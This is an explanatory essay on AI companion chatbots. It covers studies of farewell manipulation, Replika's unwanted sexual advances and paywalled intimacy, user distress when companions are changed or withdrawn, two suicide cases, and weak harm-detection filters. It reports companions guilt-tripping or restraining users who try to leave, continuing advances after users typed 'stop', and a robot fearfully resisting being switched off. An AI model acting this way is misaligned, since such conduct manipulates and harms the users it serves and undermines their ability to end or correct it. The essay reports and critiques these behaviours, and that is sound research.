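Manipulation between people usually implies a purpose. A host who cries when a guest leaves may simply be sad, not trying to make the guest stay. Language models probably don't want anything, so by this standard they might seem unable to manipulate anyone. Tomasz Hollanek, a technology ethicist at the University of Cambridge, takes almost the opposite view in The Star's *AI chatbots want you hooked* (2025). He calls these systems manipulative by definition because they are supposed to make users feel that they are talking to a person. But by that definition, "Sleep well" is as manipulative as "I'll be so lonely", so a designer can't use it to choose between them.

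Effects and incentives are more useful to examine than a chatbot's intent. One test is whether a reply gets people to do something they had decided against, without giving them a good reason. Another is whether a company that could change the reply profits from it. Similarly, if a shop's faulty till overcharges customers and the owner doesn't repair it, we can judge the problem without asking what the till intended. Joshi and colleagues accept that a chatbot can produce a dark pattern that no designer planned, but they add that differences between platforms often point to design choices.

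### The farewell study

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied goodbyes because they clearly show that a user wants to leave. To check whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, they first searched conversations for 60 phrases such as "gtg". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early web chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. The share could exceed half in long conversations. De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the makers of an app that earns money from engagement are tempted to use that moment to delay the user.

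The team then tested six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. About 59% of PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative, compared with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. These five apps averaged 37.4%.

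The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and at the time it had no advertising or paid extras. Its result shows that a companion built on a language model doesn't have to manipulate its users. But Flourish differed from the other apps in several ways, so the comparison can't show whether its purpose, its finances or its instructions to the model explain the result.

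Some of the manipulation may have come from characters designed to be possessive. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and Character.AI has a character called "possessive boyfriend". A user who chose that character might enjoy its refusal to let them go. This explanation fits Replika less well, because Replika offers a single companion and advertises it as one "who cares".

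### How long people stayed, and what they thought of the company

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these replies by having 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional company's app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

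| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay after the reply | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral goodbye) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Guilt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
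| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The study's best-known figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, is based on the number of messages, compared with people who received a neutral goodbye and sent almost none. The largest increase in time was 82 seconds, which is small for one evening, but an app can repeat the tactic daily.

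The promise of "one more thing" kept people talking because it made them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. Anger helped to explain the extra messages people sent after each tactic, but not the extra time they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had answered Jessie's manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person said again that they were leaving. While 43% of people were polite, only 15% reacted negatively, rising to 33% after the attempt at restraint. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Guilt did not explain why people stayed, but they had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might react differently.

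The experiment has two weaknesses. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, rather than because they needed to leave. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while most of the others invited an answer. A friendly question about the user's plans for tomorrow might have kept people chatting too, and without that comparison the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation. The appeal to curiosity does seem robust, however. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

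The cruder tactics may hurt the companies that use them. Guilt and restraint made readers more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and say that the company deserved to be sued. Fear of missing out had no significant effect on any of these, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The tactic that kept people longest therefore did the company the least harm. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas suggests that regulators may need to decide which of these influences are acceptable, because people are bad at noticing them. Noticing seems to help. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

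### Sexual advances and paid intimacy on Replika

A companion can also use affection to sell something. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English Google Play reviews of Replika from 2017 to 2023. They used software to find negative reviews that might be complaints of sexual harassment, then checked these by hand and kept 800. Such complaints peaked at about 3% of reviews in December 2022. These figures don't show how many users received unwanted advances, because most people never review an app and the software will have missed some complaints.

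In 177 of the reviews, users described persistent sexual behaviour, often continuing after they had objected. Another 85 reported that Replika's controls had failed. The advances continued after users pressed the downvote button, typed "stop" or chose a relationship that was not romantic. One user had set Replika to be a brother so that it wouldn't flirt, but it still did. Even some people who had paid for a romantic partner found it far more sexual than they wanted. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors.

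Ninety-three reviews described a sales pitch in which Replika typically flirted or sent a blurred picture that looked like a nude, and the app then offered a subscription to continue or to see the picture. Replika offered one user blurred lingerie pictures in the seventh message, supposedly because it had missed that user. A language model's training might lead it to flirt, but someone at Luka had to decide what the app would blur and charge for.

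*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that AI companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. The reviews support this for users who wanted a friend but were shown advertising, and are weaker evidence for it among those who wanted a romance and were content to pay.

The paywall also blocked legitimate conversation. Replika appears to have used keywords to identify the sexual content it reserved for subscribers. One reviewer wanted to discuss a personal problem that was "somewhat sexual" and could not mention it without paying. Zo's topic blocking had the same side effect, but Luka let users pay to avoid it.

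### Tracing harm back to its causes

Some harmful replies are not manipulative. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) sorts Replika's harmful behaviour into 13 types in six categories. Harassment and violence made up 34.3% of the harmful instances, and "relational transgression", which covers wrongs done within a close relationship, made up 25.9%. Replika also dismissed some users' feelings, which could hurt them without keeping them in the app. Testers can use a list like this to decide what to look for, but it doesn't explain why a companion behaves that way.

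Knox and colleagues try to explain the behaviour by tracing each harmful trait back to possible causes and forward to possible harms, though they present most of these links as hypotheses. One trait is attachment anxiety, which shows up as neediness and jealousy. A model could learn it from the many depictions of jealous lovers in its training text, and a company that rewards long conversations could reinforce it. A user might then see less of their friends to avoid upsetting the companion, and end up with fewer people to turn to. Replika users have reported the jealousy; one said his companion preferred him not to date anyone else. There is much less evidence that users cancel plans because of it. Knox and colleagues suggest a better companion would tell the user to enjoy the time with friends.

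Another trait is a tendency to make people feel protective. A companion that expresses fear or suffering may seem more lifelike, but its user may then feel unable to leave or delete it. An experiment with a small humanoid robot called Nao partly supports this. When the robot objected fearfully to being switched off, more people left it on, and many said they felt sorry for it. Knox and colleagues worry that users could resist shutting down a companion even if they believed it was dangerous.

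The lack of a natural ending may make this worse. One Replika user wrote on Reddit about wanting to be sure their companion would be all right after they were gone. Some Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and moved out. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could have a similarly happy ending, though a company that sells subscriptions has a financial incentive not to provide one.

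### The argument from business incentives

Critics often blame manipulation on the way companies make money. They argue that companies earn more when users stay, so companies develop whatever keeps users there, including manipulation. A company could make its chatbot manipulative without planning to, by testing two versions of a model and keeping the one with longer conversations, without ever reading the sentences that made the difference.

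Whether a company earns more when users stay longer depends on how it makes money. An app with advertisements can profit from every extra minute, but a subscriber pays the same for ten minutes as for three hours, and each reply uses computing power the company must pay for. A subscription business mainly needs people to renew. In the farewell study, an average of 43% of replies were manipulative in the three apps with advertisements, compared with 29% in Replika and Character.AI, which sold paid extras but carried no advertisements. But Chai, which had advertisements, had the lowest rate of the five, so the higher average comes from the other two apps with advertisements.

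It is also unclear whether companies developed these replies to increase engagement. XiaoIce's engineers openly aimed for longer conversations, but De Freitas and colleagues could not determine whether the replies they studied came from such a target, developers' instructions or the models' other training. Clinging can arise without any commercial purpose. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, a search assistant that Microsoft had no reason to make clingy, told a married reporter that he didn't love his wife and was in love with the chatbot.

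There is good evidence that manipulation keeps people in a conversation, but a company also has to consider whether they come back. The apps used guilt more often than fear of missing out, although in the experiments guilt kept people for less than half as long and made them much keener to quit. This suggests that many of the replies were not carefully optimised for profit. It is also a reason to expect worse manipulation in future, since a company that did optimise could drop the replies that annoy people and keep the ones they hardly notice.

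The incentive argument therefore explains why manipulation persists more convincingly than how it begins. A company has little reason to look for a fault that lengthens conversations. Competition may add to the pressure, since a user who finds one app less gripping has many others to try. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, cites a count of at least 337 companion products that earn revenue.

Namvarpour and colleagues note that developers often say they should not be liable for behaviour they didn't intend and can't easily trace inside a neural network. That defence is reasonable for the first jealous message, but not for a fault that users have been reporting for years. Complaints about Replika's advances rose around the time Luka let its companions send selfies, and fell after it restricted sexual features in early 2023, so the company evidently had some control. Another possible defence,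 that users choose needy or jealous characters for themselves, applies to some users but not to the person who asked for a brother.

### Why content filters miss manipulation

A content filter that checks one message at a time cannot detect manipulation that depends on context. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" contains nothing such a filter would block, and a friend might say it before mentioning a lost umbrella. It becomes manipulative when a chatbot says it every night after the user says goodbye, with nothing particular to tell them. Similarly, "I missed you" may be welcome in a romance that the user chose, but not from a companion that the user has asked three times to stop flirting.

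Banning particular sentiments helps only a little. Some laws on companion chatbots now prohibit simulated distress. This would cover "I need you" but not a chatbot's promise of one more thing, which was the tactic that worked best.

A company could instead put a guardrail at the point where a user says goodbye, since the manipulation often starts there. De Freitas and colleagues detected goodbyes with a list of only 60 phrases. An app could use a similar list to trigger a short, friendly reply with no questions, offers or pleas, and its developers could send stock farewells to each new version to check whether it tries to keep the user talking. The rule would have side effects. Characters in a story say goodbye to one another, and the app might end the scene by mistake. More seriously, a person who is thinking of suicide may also say goodbye, so the app would have to check for signs of danger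 before it sent the short reply.

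## The harm done when a companion is changed or withdrawn

Users complained less about unwanted advances after Luka restricted Replika's sexual features in early 2023. But the restriction also ended romances that other users had wanted, some of them several years old. A guardrail that a company adds late can hurt users in a way that the same guardrail at launch could not, because they have already formed attachments to their companions.

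### Replika in February 2023

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, cited press reports of tests on the app. The authority objected that children could receive sexual replies and that Replika did not check users' ages. According to Vice, people could create an account with just a name, an email address and a gender. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

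The Conversation reported that, within days, users in all countries began to lose erotic role-play, in which they and their companions acted out sexual scenes in text. Luka had not announced the change. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject", and some seemed not to remember who their users were. Complaints in The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* suggest that the new filter also reacted to non-erotic talk about the relationship.

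Luka made this worse by saying little about the change. An account that apparently belonged to its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, mentioned "additional safety measures and filters" on Reddit but didn't explain them. Moderators of the Replika forum posted links to suicide hotlines. The companions were also inconsistent. When Vice tested one, it mostly deflected requests for sex one day but suggested kissing the next.

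*What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) describes the effect on Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver. He had been in a relationship with a Replika called Lily Rose for three years and had "married" her in the app. After the change he called her "a shell of her former self", and said it broke his heart that she knew it. He found the isolation hardest, because he didn't know how to tell anyone around him that he was grieving.

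The Decoder reported that Kuyda denied the Italian order had caused the change and said Luka had been working on the filter long before the order. The timing and the size of the possible fine make this hard to accept completely. But Kuyda also cited safety and ethics, so Luka meant the change as a guardrail whether or not the order prompted it.

On March 24, Luka let users who had joined before February 1 switch back to the old version. Kuyda said a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had done so, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). This doesn't show that few people cared, because Kuyda gave the figure only a day after the announcement and most Replika users had no subscription, which erotic role-play officially required. Replika had about 2 million users, so even 2% of all users would have been 40,000 people.

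### Whether it is still the same companion

Butterworth could still open the app and talk to a character called Lily Rose, but he felt that he had lost her. This is called identity discontinuity, a user's sense that the changed chatbot is no longer the same individual.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) suggests that people judge whether a companion is still the same one from three kinds of information, some more important than others: the features they recognise it by, such as its face or voice; how it usually behaves; and what it is to them, including their shared history. The theory is about robots and still needs testing, but it fits Replika well. The update left Lily Rose's pink hair and face tattoo alone but changed how she behaved towards her "husband".

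Psychologists have similarly found that a change in someone's morality or personality does more to make them seem a different person than memory loss does, including when the person is a relative with a degenerative brain disease. If people judge chatbots the same way, a company that replaces a companion's language model may do less to make it seem the same by keeping every stored memory than by preserving its morality and personality.

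### What Replika's users felt and wrote

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of such losses. In the first, 101 members of Replika forums rated eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. They rated Replika above a close friend and below only a close family member. They were unusually committed users, since 72% had monthly subscriptions. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may have had fewer close human ties than most people.

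The researchers then asked 120 users, whom they recruited with the help of Replika's chief executive, to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. Participants rated how much they would mourn each one on a scale from 0 to 100. Replika scored 64, compared with 47 for their favourite brand and 75 for a pet. It also scored higher than their favourite app, car, voice assistant and game character. But participants expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing their favourite app, which suggests that by mourning they meant more than annoyance at losing a useful product.

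De Freitas and colleagues studied how people reacted to a real loss by collecting 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023. Software classified the tone of each post. The shares of negative posts in the table come from the daily averages.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
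| Negative share of posts | 25% | 38% |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts became six times as common, but total posting had quadrupled, so part of the increase simply reflects a busier forum. The researchers therefore compared the daily share of negative posts with the same weeks of 2022, when nothing similar had happened. The share rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022:

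0.11 − (−0.01) = 0.12

Removing erotic role-play from Replika therefore seems to have raised the negative share by about 12 points, and the share stayed high for nearly a month. Updates in general did not have this effect, since the share fell by 4 points after Luka added a feature called Ask Replika that June.

Some of this negativity was ordinary anger at a company. Five times as many posts mentioned refunds as mental health. But when two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad, they found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 linked it to the loss of the writer's Replika.

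*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a larger study by the same team. The study found that the share of negative posts about Replika rose from 13% to 38%, with a smaller rise among ChatGPT users after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The lower starting figure for Replika shows how much these percentages depend on which posts researchers include and how they classify them.

### Experiments with imagined updates

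Forum posts can't separate the effect of the change from that of the publicity around it, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran two experiments. In one, 320 users of various companion apps imagined that their companion had received an update. Some read that it would think and act as before, and others read that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn the original companion, on a scale from 0 to 100.

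| | No way back | Old version available |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

Offering to restore the old version reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold, but people still mourned it more than an unchanged one. When the companion had not changed, the offer increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. A company that makes this offer after every routine update could therefore worry users needlessly.

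The other experiment tested how 302 users reacted to improvements in their companion. An update that made the companion better at understanding language raised expected mourning only slightly, from 14 to 21. Expected mourning averaged 40 in another group, who read that their companion could now talk to thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Both groups rated the new version as technically more capable.

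The better language skills made the companion seem much less like the same individual, raising identity discontinuity from 18 to 46, but caused little mourning. Identity discontinuity therefore can't fully explain people's grief. People apparently accept some change in who a companion is, as long as it doesn't damage the relationship.

These experiments provide causal evidence only about what people expect to feel, and people may misjudge how they would react. They also measured mourning but not mental health, although the paper presents them as evidence about both.

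### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues looked beyond Replika. They found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 and sorted them by what had changed.

| What the company did | Events | For safety or regulatory reasons | Cut off part of the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a character, model or whole service | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Reduced how much users could chat or keep | 7 | 2 | 4 |
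| Narrowed what users could talk about | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Changed the underlying model | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Closed one way of reaching the companion | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Removed a feature (Replika's erotic role-play) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 22 |

Eleven disruptions had commercial or organisational reasons, such as a lack of money, and five came from ordinary product development. One event had two reasons. The researchers also rated each disruption as high or low on four risk factors that a company could check in advance:

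- Relational discontinuity: the change removes or severely restricts something the relationship relied on, as in the last column of the table.
- Population vulnerability: it directly affects children, people with mental health conditions or another group at particular risk.
- Communication deficit: the company does not explain it adequately beforehand.
- Transition-support deficit: users get no practical help, such as a way to export their chats, a refund or a chance to say farewell.

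For 19 of the disruptions, Do and colleagues had enough data to study how people wrote on Reddit. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software estimated how many expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts each day, and measured the tone and intensity of language about grief. In simplified form, the statistical model for each measure was

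y = a + bt + cx + D(θ + ψt)

Here t is the number of days from the change, a is the normal level and b is the existing trend. The term cx allows for what was happening on three unrelated forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. D is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, so θ is the immediate jump and ψ is the change in the daily trend.

After an average disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. Language about grief also became more intense. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is less certain than those for anxiety and stress, because its 95% interval ran from a decrease of about 1% to an increase of about 25%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% increase in the odds would mean roughly one more such post in every 900.

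The kind of disruption mattered more. When a change cut off part of the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 45.6% compared with other changes, and the odds of loneliness by a further 35.2%. A lack of practical help was associated with a further 49.2% rise in the odds of loneliness. The vulnerability of the population made no clear difference. But four risk factors are difficult to estimate from 19 events, and the interval around the 45.6% figure ran from about 10% to 91%.

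The study provides little evidence about how long the distress lasts. After the initial jump, stress began to fall relative to its earlier trend. At that rate, the jump would have been cancelled after about 15 days, just after the data end. The average trends in anxiety and suicidal expression did not clearly change.

Do and colleagues counted a change as a disruption only if users had either lost access to a companion altogether or been recorded reacting badly to the change. The averages therefore describe changes that had already upset people, and typical updates probably cause much less distress than the averages suggest.

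### Changes made for safety

Do and colleagues did not include the reason for a change in their statistical model, so their results can't show directly whether users take safety measures better or worse than other disruptions. Their counts suggest that the safety changes were no gentler. Relational discontinuity, in which a change cuts off part of the relationship, was the factor most consistently linked to distress. It occurred in 11 to 14 of the 15 changes made for safety or regulatory reasons, compared with 8 to 11 of the other 15.

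All five restrictions on what users could talk about had safety or regulatory reasons. None came with adequate warning, and only one came with any practical help. Replika's removal of erotic role-play came with neither. A company that has just discovered a danger has a reason to act at once, because a month's notice means another month of exposure. That excuse is weaker for Luka if, as Kuyda said, it had planned its filter for a long time.

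The category also includes changes that aren't safety measures in the usual sense, such as Character.AI's removal of characters after copyright claims and changes that app stores required. A clean comparison would separate these from measures like Character.AI's exclusion of minors, and match each safety measure with a commercial change that took away something similar.

### Shutdowns and advance notice

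Commercial shutdowns show what users go through when a companion disappears for reasons unrelated to safety. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users of the companion app Soulmate learned in September 2023 that they had about a week left with their companions. Jaime Banks, a professor at Syracuse University, got ethics approval within about a day and questioned 58 users shortly before and after the closure.

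Most users described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death, though some were only disappointed. Many decided what to do together with the companion, and most coped by recreating its persona on another platform. Banks told Scientific American that users understood the chatbot was not a real person but considered their feelings about the connection real.

Moxie was a companion robot for children aged five to ten, including children with autism and similar conditions. Its maker, Embodied, closed after a funding round collapsed. Do and colleagues credited Embodied with giving notice and releasing OpenMoxie, which was meant to keep the robot's basic functions working. But Cagiltay and colleagues, whom they cite, found that the closure still placed a substantial emotional and technical burden on families. Parents may have had to explain to a young child why the robot would stop talking while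 also trying to install new software on it.

Advance notice probably helps, though the evidence is thin. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended than when it stopped suddenly. The most attached people benefited most from the warning. But losing a character in an experiment is very different from losing a partner of three years.

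Do and colleagues found no clear immediate benefit from good communication on Reddit, although depression later grew faster when communication had been poor. Their method may hide some of the benefit, because Soulmate's users could start grieving when they learned of the closure a week in advance, and the statistical model would have included that week in their normal state.

Researchers could now make a more direct comparison between the users of two Chinese apps. Rules banning services that encourage emotional dependence took effect in China on July 15, 2026, and Sixth Tone reports that two large companies dropped their companion features that day. Alibaba's Qwen shut them down immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app. Doubao's users already had doubts about the move, because the apps' servers are not connected and a transferred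 character might not be the one they knew.

### Whether late guardrails harm users

These cases suggest a simple argument. Users suffer when a companion changes, and late guardrails change companions, so late guardrails harm users.

The evidence supports the claim that some users suffer when a company takes away something their relationship relied on, but not the broader premise that any change causes suffering. The imagined improvement in language skills caused little mourning, and Ask Replika did not make the forums more negative.

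Some late guardrails leave the companion unchanged. An adult who passes an age check, for example, can return to the same companion. Luka might have been able to stop Replika from making unsolicited advances without changing Lily Rose. But the company may not have known how to do this at the time. Users reported that typing "stop" often failed, and The Decoder quotes Kuyda as saying that Luka couldn't yet see how to make unfiltered conversation safe for everyone.

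With both premises corrected, the argument shows that some guardrails added late harm some existing users. Critics have several reasons to think even this harm is smaller than it looks.

People who post on forums are not typical users. The 3,784 people in the Replika data were about 0.2% of Replika's users, so their posts can't show how common the distress was. The experiments with imagined updates reached a broader group, most of whom thought of their companion as a friend and paid nothing for it. These participants also expected to mourn a companion that turned cold. De Freitas told Boles that the average person would probably react less strongly than people on Reddit, but would still react.

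Counting words is also a poor substitute for a diagnosis. Someone who writes "I want to die" may be exaggerating, and software trained on a suicide forum might flag a moderator's list of hotlines as suicidal. De Freitas and colleagues partly dealt with this by reading posts themselves. Of 100 posts they examined for serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, and in 32 of those the writer blamed the changes in Replika. These posts are evidence of real distress, but nobody knows how many of the writers needed treatment or harmed themselves.

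A more fundamental objection is that severe distress reveals dependence, so losing the companion might eventually do the user good. Grief alone is poor evidence of dependence, since the widower would grieve for his companion without being dependent on it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review that examined 12 studies and found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no convincing evidence of a distinct behavioural addiction.

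Giving up a chatbot can still help some people. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks were still less lonely two weeks after they started using them again. But 84% of them used AI mostly for productivity, and they had agreed to stop and knew they could go back. Nobody seems to have followed Replika's users long enough to learn whether those who lost a partner were better off a year later. If some of them were dependent, that would be a reason to withdraw the companion gradually, because the people who rely on it most are likely to suffer most when it disappears suddenly.

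The strongest objection to these studies is that they measure the harm a change does but not the harm it prevents. A man who loses Lily Rose may post about it, but a child who never receives a sexual message has nothing to post about, and neither does a user who set Replika to be a brother and no longer has to fend off its advances. Because De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure the benefits of Luka's decision, their results can't show that it was wrong. They do show that it did enough harm to justify looking for a way to protect children that took less away from adults.

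Much of the harm also came from Luka's delay in limiting romantic conversations. According to The Decoder, Kuyda said Luka had considered limiting them around 2018, but kept them because users said they helped with loneliness and sadness. Replika's former head of AI told Tong that the company later emphasized sexual role-play because it sold subscriptions, but Kuyda disputes this. If Luka had set the limit then, some lonely people would have missed a comfort, but fewer would have built a marriage on a feature the company could remove. Knox and colleagues treat the risk of a shutdown as a flaw in a companion's design that exists long before any shutdown.

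### The difficulty with going back

De Freitas and colleagues tested only one remedy, restoring the old version. It suits safety measures badly because it also restores whatever the company was trying to remove. Luka had strengthened its age checks, but it offered the old Replika to people based on when they had joined. This protected existing relationships, but Luka relied on users' own choices to separate those who wanted a sexual partner from those who had complained about one.

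A company can help users with less risk by letting them export their conversations, giving them time to say goodbye, or refunding their subscriptions, none of which requires bringing back a dangerous feature. Such measures are still rare. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending for these relationships.

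Butterworth switched the old Lily Rose back on at three in the morning and was delighted, but he soon worried that Luka's developers would forget her as an obsolete model.

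## Suicide risk and crisis responses

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may tell it about suicidal thoughts they have hidden from everyone else. Two deaths that became public in 2023 and 2024 led companies to add safeguards for this situation.

### Two deaths

A Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with Eliza, the default character on the Chai app. He had two children and had become increasingly anxious about climate change. In March 2023 his widow told the newspaper La Libre that he would still be alive without those conversations. This is her judgment, and nobody can verify what he would have done without the app.

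Chai responded by showing a notice below the chat when users raised potentially unsafe subjects. Vice then found that the bot would still give dangerous information about suicide when asked. Belgian authorities began investigating Chai in July 2024. In March 2026, Australia's eSafety Commissioner said that Chai had not directed users to support services even when it detected self-harm in their messages.

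Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. Over several months he had formed an emotional relationship with a Character.AI character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the company that October. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report by two US consumer groups, says the lawsuit alleged that the site's characters used sexually explicit and abusive language with him, that he withdrew from other people, and that the characters neither intervened nor offered help when he shared suicidal thoughts. In his last message he asked what the character would say if he could come home right now, and it asked him to do so.

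Character.AI removed the character and several related ones. In December 2024 it gave users under 18 a separate model, with filters on both their messages and the model's replies, and began notifying users after an hour of continuous use. It barred minors from open-ended chat a year later.

In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five families' lawsuits, including the Setzer case and one over Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in 2023. Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology, joined the settlement. The terms are not public, and no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to either death. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month. An unredacted filing in that case, released in October, includes further allegations that characters encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting. The state has not yet proved them. After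 the company filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported. Other families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT.

### What individual cases can show

These cases show that a companion chatbot can fail a person in danger. They can't show how often this happens, or whether the person would otherwise have lived. Suppose that 20 million people use a chatbot, and that people like them die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year:

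20,000,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 2,000

About 2,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some would have used it heavily in their last weeks, because distress can lead people to chat more. If the chatbot raised or lowered the suicide rate by 5%, there would be 100 more or fewer deaths a year, but the transcripts alone could not show which deaths it had caused, and no survivor could be certain it had saved them. The students who credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts face the same uncertainty.

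Publicity also distorts the count. A death becomes a known case only if relatives find the messages and decide to speak publicly, so there may be other deaths that nobody has connected with a chatbot.

### How a crisis protocol works

A full crisis protocol has five steps:

1. **Detection.** A word list or a classifier checks the user's messages for signs of risk and may estimate how serious it is. Clinicians distinguish a wish to be dead from active thoughts of suicide, and treat an intention to act as more urgent than either.
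2. **Change of reply.** The software discards the character's draft, or instructs the model to leave the role-play, ask whether the user is safe and withhold information about methods.
3. **Hotline message.** The app shows a crisis line or an emergency number. Fixed text is safer here, because a language model can invent a number.
4. **Human review or alert.** The company passes the conversation to trained staff, or notifies a parent or an emergency contact.
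5. **Continuation.** The software ends the chat, or lets it go on under stricter rules and determines how long those rules last.

Human review is the only step that can bring in another person without the user's cooperation. However, it is expensive, and a false alarm exposes a private conversation to a stranger. The records can also outlast the emergency. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale included its risk scores for users it had flagged.

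### Hints and fiction

A filter that judges one message at a time can miss a risk that several messages reveal together. Suppose that 0.5% of users are at risk, so the odds are 1 to 199, and that certain remarks are four times as common among people at risk as among others. A user might mention sleeping badly, feel like a burden, give a pet to a neighbour and thank the character for everything. If the remarks are independent of one another, then

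odds after n remarks = (1 / 199) × 4ⁿ

One remark raises the probability of risk to only about 2%, but four raise it to 56%. Software could add up the evidence in this way, but ordinary sadness can produce several of these remarks at once, and the text that the filter reads may not include all the remarks made on different days.

Role-play makes it harder to tell what a message means. In Setzer's last exchange, "home" could have meant a place in the story, and neither message contained a word that belongs on a blocklist. A chatbot that stays in character will respond to the story. It could instead break character and ask directly what the user meant, which might help someone in danger but would also interrupt many people who were only writing fiction.

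Existing filters are weak even at recognising harmful replies from the companion. CompanionHarm, a benchmark that Zhang, Meng and colleagues released in 2026, contains 1,391 real conversations, 420 of them labelled unsafe. It covers 13 kinds of harm, including suicide and self-harm. CompanionGuard, the filter from Liao, Li and colleagues, missed about two thirds of the unsafe conversations. Its overall accuracy was about 73%, but labelling every conversation safe would have achieved 70%. Judging from the reported scores, Llama Guard 3, which had the same list of harms, caught only 71 of the 420.

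CompanionGuard was also poor at identifying the type of harm, with an average F1 score of 19 out of 100 across the categories. That matters because a crisis protocol must identify suicide risk before it can show the right message. But these scores combine all 13 harms, so they are only indirect evidence about detecting suicide risk.

Benchmarks like this don't measure how often companions behave badly. CompanionHarm and *AICompanionBench* (2026) both draw on Replika chats that users shared on Reddit, but about 30% of CompanionHarm's conversations are labelled unsafe, compared with 78% of the 2,123 in *AICompanionBench*. The difference probably comes from how the researchers chose and labelled the conversations.

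### Safeguards in long conversations

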